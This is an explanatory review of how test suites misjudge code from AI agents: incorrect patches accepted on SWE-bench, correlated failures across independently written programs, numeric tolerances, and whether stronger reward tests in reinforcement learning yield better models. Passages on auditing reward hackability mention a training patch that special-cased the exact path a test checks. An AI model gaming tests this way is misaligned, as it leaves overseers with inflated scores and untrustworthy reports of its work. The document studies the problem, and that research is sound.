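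Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and 6 fixed it only for some inputs. Three made harmful changes unrelated to the problem, and two contained plain errors, such as using an undefined name. Half of the 22 had passed every test in the project.

The researchers then estimated how many of all the accepted patches were wrong. The inspected sample was 28.6% incorrect (22 of 77), which would mean about 74 of the 260. Another 23 patches had failed the projects' own tests without PatchDiff noticing a difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. Each agent had attempted 500 tasks, so 97 wrong patches inflate the average score by about 6 points. (The paper gives 6.4 in its main text and 6.2 in its abstract.)

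This calculation assumes that wrong patches are as common among the 183 uninspected patches as among the 77 inspected ones. With sampling error alone, the estimate could range from about 5 to 8 points. The 51 undecided patches matter more, because the estimate counts them all as correct. If they were all wrong, the same arithmetic would give about 18 points. PatchDiff may also have missed wrong patches, since it used a small model and tested only functions that existing tests already called. Six points is therefore a cautious estimate.

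### When the task does not settle the answer

The undecided patches differ from the developers' fix on details that the task description doesn't specify. In one task, Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because Python cannot save the figure's canvas. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving, so a reloaded figure has none. The developers' fix makes the canvas available again after reloading. The only requirement in the bug report is that saving works, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether a reloaded figure needs a canvas.

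A maintainer might know the answer at once, but an agent that has only the bug report has to guess.

The most common source of differences, in 36 of the 77 cases, was that both patches changed the same behaviour in different ways. In 21 cases the agent's patch did something extra, such as handling an unusual input, and in only 4 it left out something the developers had changed. Extra behaviour accounted for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches, although it can also make a program more robust.

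Sometimes the developers' fix looks like the faulty one. SymPy can turn a tuple, a fixed list of values, into Python code. Python requires a comma after the value in a one-element tuple, as in `(1,)`. Learn-by-Interact's patch adds the comma only to one-element tuples. The developers' fix, as the paper prints it, adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. Step 4 of PatchDiff repairs tests to agree with the developers' fix, so a test on the empty tuple would count this difference against the agent.

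Wu and colleagues write that a difference is strongest as evidence when the task permits the input and the requirement determines the output. The SymPy point meets both conditions. The differences for two of the four patches that the researchers judged correct fail the first condition, because the tests used inputs for which the program's behavior is unspecified. A benchmark that rejected every patch with a difference would remove many wrong patches, but it would also reject these correct ones and an unknown number of the 51.

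### Can programs written separately share a mistake?

A tester who has no reference can compare programs that different people wrote from the same specification. Some safety systems have used this method. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement turned the signals red.

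Systems that compare two programs' outputs treat disagreement as a sign of a fault, which they can do without knowing the right answer. A system with three or more programs can also adopt the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Both methods miss a fault that the programs share. Engineers often assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong on the same input.

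Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a test of whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. On each test, the researchers compared the program's 241 true-or-false outputs with those of a reference program.

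Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, so similar teaching does not fully explain the shared failures.

Some shared faults came from the geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

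Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what the experiment involved. They limited their conclusion to this one problem, and claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

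In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the original specification to five agent tools, running models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

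Most of the shared failures came from one mistake. The program must determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. When the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

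Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Over half of the single-program total came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group can outvote it. Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. Although 11,844 groups had no failures, the other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419.

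Agents may have unusual trouble with this one specification, so a broader study is useful. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examines programs from 12 models for 224 contest problems. For each pair of programs, it compares the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance alone would make both fail the same test once on average (6 × 5 / 30).

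Failures overlapped significantly more than chance would predict in 65.9% of pairs of programs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on unusual ones. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if their failures had been independent, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so using different models is a better way to get varied mistakes than using different prompts.

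Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder for every program. The vote still gives the wrong answer when a majority fails a hard test.

### How much is agreement worth?

Two programs can fail on the same input and still give different wrong answers, which a comparison would catch. The value of agreement depends on how often wrong answers match. Suppose each of two programs is right on an input with probability p, independently of the other, and two wrong answers match with probability m. If the specification allows one answer,

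P(both right given that they agree) = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²m]

| Chance that each program is right, p | m = 0.01 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 31% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 71% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 98% | 95% |

Agreement between two programs, even poor ones, is convincing evidence that their answer is right when wrong answers rarely match. But if wrong answers usually match, an answer that two poor programs share can be less likely to be right than the answer of one program alone, as in the top right cell.

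Measurements of how often language models make the same mistake come mostly from multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one collection of results, compared with 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time on a second collection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

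These values of m probably exaggerate the problem for code. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cautions that agreement also depends on how attractive those wrong answers are. A function that returns a list can be wrong in many ways, so two wrong lists seldom match unless both programs contain the same mistake, such as dropping duplicates. A yes-or-no output is the worst case, because any two wrong answers are identical and m is 1.

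It is unclear whether better models will make agreement more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The first study measured whether wrong answers match, and the second measured whether programs fail the same tests, so both results could be true.

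### Choosing the most common answer

A developer who samples many programs from a model can select one by agreement. The developer runs them all on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs and picks a program from the largest group. CodeT, a method from 2022, also had the model write tests. It grouped programs that passed the same tests, then favoured groups with many programs and many passed tests.

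Suppose a model writes ten sorting programs, four of them correct, and we group the programs by output. If the other six make six different mistakes, the correct programs form the largest group once the inputs expose those mistakes. If all six drop duplicates, the largest group on [2, 2, 1] is wrong, and sampling a hundred programs instead of ten would make the wrong choice more certain. If no input contains a repeated number, all ten programs fall into one group, and their agreement doesn't show whether they handle duplicates correctly.

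Selection by agreement therefore picks the model's most common behaviour, which is a good choice when the model produces the correct behaviour more often than any single wrong one. Disagreement is also useful, because it identifies inputs for which a person should decide the answer. In the example with six identical mistakes, the programs split six to four on the input [2, 2, 1], and anyone who reads the specification can see that the four are right.

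### When is a small difference a real one?

Comparing outputs is harder when they are decimal numbers. Computers store most of these approximately and can round the result of each calculation, so two programs can disagree even when their formulas are algebraically equal. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again, because the next number the format can represent is 10¹⁶ + 2. So (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

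McKeeman dealt with rounding by printing only a few digits of each number. This hides most rounding differences but not all. To three digits, 1.2349999 becomes 1.23 and 1.2350001 becomes 1.24. Testers more often set a tolerance, the largest difference they will ignore. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, and a relative tolerance is a fraction of the expected value. Both can go wrong:

| Expected | Program's output | Absolute tolerance of 0.001 | Relative tolerance of 1% |
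|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0, from a program that always returns 0 | accepts | rejects |
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁷, from harmless rounding | accepts | rejects |
| 5,000,000 | 5,000,000.5, from harmless rounding | rejects | accepts |

Many tools add the two tolerances together, which handles the last two rows. The first row still needs an absolute tolerance smaller than the answers that matter. Widening the tolerance lowers the false rejection rate but raises the false acceptance rate, so the tester has to know how much rounding a correct program might produce.

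The interceptor experiments show how easily a tolerance can itself create differences between programs. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision, because rounding had caused apparent failures in an earlier experiment. Four programs used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles. Angles of 0.0002 and 0.0004 radians differ by a factor of two, but their cosines differ by only 0.00000006, so a function with a tolerance of one part in a million would treat the cosines as equal.

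Knight and Leveson count that as the programmers' mistake. Ron and colleagues describe a similar case in which the specification is at fault. One condition is that the angle at a point is less than π − ε, where ε is a given margin. A program can instead measure the angle on the other side of the point and check whether it is more than π + ε. The two checks give the same answer in exact arithmetic.

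The two programs can differ under a relative tolerance, because the second threshold is larger and so the function ignores a larger difference. Take ε = 1 and a tolerance of one part in a million. The function ignores differences up to about 0.0000021 at the first threshold and 0.0000041 at the second. If an angle is 0.000003 below the first threshold, the first program finds it smaller, but the second finds its angle equal to its threshold. The reference program measured the inside angle, so the researchers recorded a failure for programs that measured the outside angle, although the specification does not say which angle to use.

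## Does a stronger test suite produce a better model?

Property-based, mutation and differential testing can expose wrong programs that an existing test suite accepts. Adding the new tests to a training reward could make the score more accurate and may also help the model learn to write better code, but a more accurate score doesn't guarantee better code.

The earlier model's programs are 50% `sort_d`, 45% `sort_a` and 5% `sort_c`. It scores 55% on the two original tests. Adding a third test, on [2, 2, 1], lowers the score to the correct 50% without changing the model. Only a training experiment can show whether a model becomes a better programmer when the third test is part of its reward.

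### How many training tasks accept wrong patches

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the tests behind such rewards accept wrong patches. On 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch by Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the developers' fix. With patches by the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, the tests accepted such patches on between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks. Like the false acceptance rate a, these figures depend on both the tests and the model that writes the patches.

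The figure for SWE-bench Verified was 28.6%, or 14 tasks, in an earlier version of the audit. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the developers' own fix or a trivial rewording of it.

The corrected rates may still be too high, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be just as good. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks also come from only two projects, Astropy and Django.

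A weak test harms training only if the model submits a wrong patch that passes it. Rajan therefore also examined patches that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on an input that the bug report describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed these and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. One contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks.

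When a second model also reviewed the patches, the share judged wrong was 6.4% if both reviewers had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one did. No person checked the labels. The same kind of review found rates of 5.4% and 2.3% in two other training collections. The tests therefore rewarded wrong code much less often than the share of weak tasks might suggest.

### Checking a new test against the reference

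Repairing weak tests can easily introduce new faults. Rajan had a model write tests to reject wrong patches, then ran them on the developers' fixes. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some of the failing tests had a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the documented behavior.

The usual safeguard is to run each new test on the reference patch and discard it if it fails. The sorting example shows what this can and can't catch, with `sort_d` as the reference:

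| New test | `sort_d` (reference) | `sort_c` (wrong) | `insertion_sort` (correct) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 1, 2] | fails | fails | fails | discarded |
| [2, 1] gives [1, 2] | passes | passes | passes | kept, but doesn't catch `sort_c` |
| The code contains `sorted(xs)` | passes | fails | fails | kept, but rejects a correct program |
| [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2, 2] | passes | fails | passes | kept, and useful |

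Also running the test on a known wrong program catches the fault in the second row, which was common in the audit. In the runs that used the safeguard, a model judged that certain tests would block a wrong patch. Running the tests could check 42 of these judgments, and in 16 of those 42 cases the test passed on both the wrong patch and the reference.

Catching the third kind of fault requires a correct program that differs from the reference. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Microsoft Azure tool whose help message omitted an option. The only test of the fix requires `usage()` to return the message as a string, because the developers' version happens to do so. A patch that adds the option to the printed message solves the reported problem but fails the test.

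The safeguard also assumes that the reference patch is correct. Liu and colleagues used a language model to review 17,861 training tasks, and it flagged 926 of them (about 5%) as having a developers' patch that did not fully fix the reported problem.

### The same model trained with weak and strong tests

In a preregistered study, Zhang tested directly whether weak tests lead to a worse model. Zhang chose the main comparison and how to judge it before collecting the data.

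The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, and 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang trained two versions that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One used MBPP's original tests (about 3 per task), and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per task). Each version trained for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Zhang then scored both on 292 other tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, using only the extra tests.

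During training, the reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On the held-out tasks, the model trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as acceptably small. The weaker original tests distorted the training score much more than they affected the model's performance on held-out tasks.

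However, neither version improved much. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A true gap of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, so the result doesn't rule out a loss that would matter if it grew in proportion with longer training.

### What the weak tests rewarded

The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, and Zhang classified every one. About half (47.57%, 95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) were wrong. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. Some of these tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't permit, or required a convention that the task doesn't state.

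The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more of these faults. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect rewards, one that accepts too many wrong programs and one that rejects some correct ones. The held-out scores also came from the extra tests, and this would tend to favour the version trained on them.

Wrong programs could have become more common during training. In 11.9% of the GRPO groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra tests, so the update reinforced only wrong programs.

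Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On the task where genuine errors were most common, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the tasks where wrong programs persistently earned rewards. These seem to be ordinary errors that the tests failed to correct, rather than a shortcut the model learned to exploit.

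Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the held-out gap below 1.5 points | yes | yes | yes |
| Rewarded programs failing the extra tests that were genuinely wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Gain from the extra tests on held-out tasks with weak original tests | +1.60 points | −1.39 points | positive, but uncertain |

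In the last row, where we would expect to see any damage, the results for the first two models go in opposite directions. The 63% for Llama comes from a less thorough review than the 48% for Qwen.

Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and found no increase in the share of groups where every passing program was wrong. The evidence against an increase is fairly strong for DeepSeek but weaker for Llama, where the statistical test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points roughly 63% of the time.

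All three models have between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks are short functions, so the results provide little evidence about large models that work on whole projects. Zhang is the study's only author and relied on language models to run much of the analysis, so a replication by another group would be useful.

### Stronger tests for whole projects

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in that setting, although their model was still small. They trained Qwen3.5-4B as a coding agent on tasks from real Python projects. They first checked that each task had working fail-to-pass tests, and 17,861 did.

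On 5,351 of these tasks, or 30%, a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. In one task from Pillow, an imaging library, a function should invert a black-and-white image. The test calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes.

The researchers had a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, strengthen the tests for these tasks. They gave it the developers' fix, but it had to base each new requirement on the bug report or the project's established behaviour. For example, one test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently to check that a list had one element. The second argument of `assertTrue` is only an error message, so the test accepted any non-empty list. The new version checks the list's exact contents.

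This produced two versions of the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the strengthened ones. The table compares models trained on each, scored on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified:

| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | at most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks mastered by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

A task counts as mastered once all eight attempts in a group pass. The model trained with strengthened tests mastered fewer tasks but did better on the held-out problems at every checkpoint the researchers compared, so judging the two models by their training progress would have favored the worse one.

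This comparison separates the effect of the tests from that of the choice of tasks. Its main weakness is that most comparisons in the study used a single seed. Elsewhere, runs of the same method differed by up to about 2 points, so the 3.6-point lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also checked only 20 of the strengthened suites directly against a wrong patch that the original tests had accepted.

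### When better data also means different tasks

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues selected 7,500 tasks whose description, tests and reference patch agreed, after rewriting 1,233 of the descriptions. They trained one model on these tasks and another on 7,500 tasks that had passed the basic check, most of which they had rejected in the selection. The model trained on the selected tasks scored higher at all five checkpoints. The two sets differed in their tasks and descriptions as well as their tests, so the gain can't be credited to stronger tests alone.

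Training on the selected tasks raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%. But the same base model had already reached 62.0% in an earlier run on R2E-Gym tasks with their original tests, about 28% of which accept a plausible wrong patch. On two versions of SWE-Bench Pro, the selected tasks brought no improvement over that run. Both models scored 38.3% on one version. On the other, the model trained on the selected tasks scored 59.7% and the earlier one 60.5%.

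The model trained with weak tests still gained almost 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the theory described earlier, in which a model keeps improving as long as J is above 0 and it can't exploit the errors. The two runs differed in other settings too, so they do not prove that selection is useless.

*HardTests* and *CodeContests+*, two 2025 collections of programming-contest tests, also report that training with improved tests produced better models. In both, the new tests reject fewer correct programs than the old tests, so the gains can't be attributed only to catching more wrong programs.

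### Learning to write tests

A model might also become a better programmer by practising finding bugs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches that of a reference solution. In the second, the test must also expose the error in a particular wrong program taken from the model's own recent attempts. Starting with the second stage gave the model almost no rewards to learn from.

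The table gives the percentage of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on LiveCodeBench and on TACO, another set of contest problems. The "chosen" columns show the results when the model wrote 16 programs for each TACO problem, or 32 for LiveCodeBench, and its own tests picked one:

| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
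| None | 5.6 | 5.8 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Programs only | 11.2 | 11.9 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Tests only | 7.9 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Programs and tests | 12.3 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

Training the model to write tests as well as programs improved single-attempt results by only 1.2 and 2.1 points over training on programs alone. The gain was much larger, at 8.6 and 6.4 points, when the model's tests were used to choose among its programs.

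The reward for a program always came from the datasets' own tests rather than the generated ones. This experiment therefore shows the value of learning to write tests, but it doesn't show whether rewarding programs with better tests helps. Both methods trained for 450 steps on the same problems, but Xu and colleagues do not compare their running times.

They also derive when such tests can be trusted to choose. Let α be the share of generated tests with a wrong expected output. Let δ be the smallest chance that a test correctly exposes any one of the wrong candidates. If the tests are independent, at least one of the N candidates is correct and δ is greater than α, then with K tests

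P(a wrong program is chosen) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2)

More tests therefore help reliably only if they catch wrong programs more often than they give wrong answers. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, the formula gives a limit below 100% only if δ − α is more than about 0.58. The main experiments use small numbers of tests, so their measured scores are better evidence than the formula.

### Can the results be reconciled?

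| Comparison | Same tasks? | What differed besides the reward tests | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | yes | nothing by design | 0.20 points |
| Liu and colleagues, strengthened tests | yes | when tasks left the training set | at least 3.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues, selected tasks | no | tasks and descriptions | ahead at all five checkpoints |
| Xu and colleagues | yes | practice in writing tests; the reward tests stayed the same | 1.2 and 2.1 points |

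Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the tests that determine the reward, and they may conflict less than they seem. All the tasks in the strengthening experiment had weak tests, but only 77 of Zhang's 250 (31%) did. The agent in the strengthening experiment also had much more to gain from training. It started at about 47% and improved by roughly 12 points with the strengthened tests and 8 with the original ones, so its gain was about 30% smaller with the weak tests.

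If weak tests cause damage in proportion to their share of the tasks and to the total gain, we would expect a gap in Zhang's experiment of about

0.31 × 0.30 × 2 points ≈ 0.2 points

This is too crude to be a prediction, and it agrees with Zhang's 0.20 partly by luck. But it shows that a noticeable effect in one experiment can be consistent with almost no effect in the other.

The training methods may also explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues removed a task once all eight attempts in a group passed, so weak tests could end practice on a task before the model had learned to solve it. Zhang kept training on the same 250 tasks. Large projects may also give a model more ways to write a patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem, as the growing gaps in SpecBench suggest.

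A decisive experiment would train a larger model on project tasks, using several random seeds, changing only the tests, and varying the share of tasks with weak tests. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence that better tests give more accurate scores is stronger than the evidence that they produce better models.

### What stronger tests cost

More tests take longer to run. Zhang's extra tests increased the number of checks per program about 34-fold. Those checks may take little time for a short function, but a large project's tests can be slow. Strengthening the tests for one project task typically took Qwen3.8-27B around 30 rounds of work. Liu and colleagues left project tasks out of their main run with the 4-billion-parameter model because rebuilding and checking the software environments would have exceeded their budget.

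Using generated tests to choose a program takes extra computation every time the model answers. In Xu and colleagues' TACO experiment, the small model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. Each test took nearly a quarter as many tokens as a program, so the procedure used about 20 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Stronger tests can also reject good solutions. *Arctic-SWE* reports a review of 17,861 tasks in which the tests for 17.6% rejected a correct patch because it differed from the developers' version. Adding more checks to those tasks would not fix this and could make it worse.

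A trainer can save work by repairing only the tests that most need it. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted which tasks would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of those rewards came from 18 of the 250 tasks. Someone still has to read the failures on these tasks, because some of them are correct programs that the extra tests wrongly reject.
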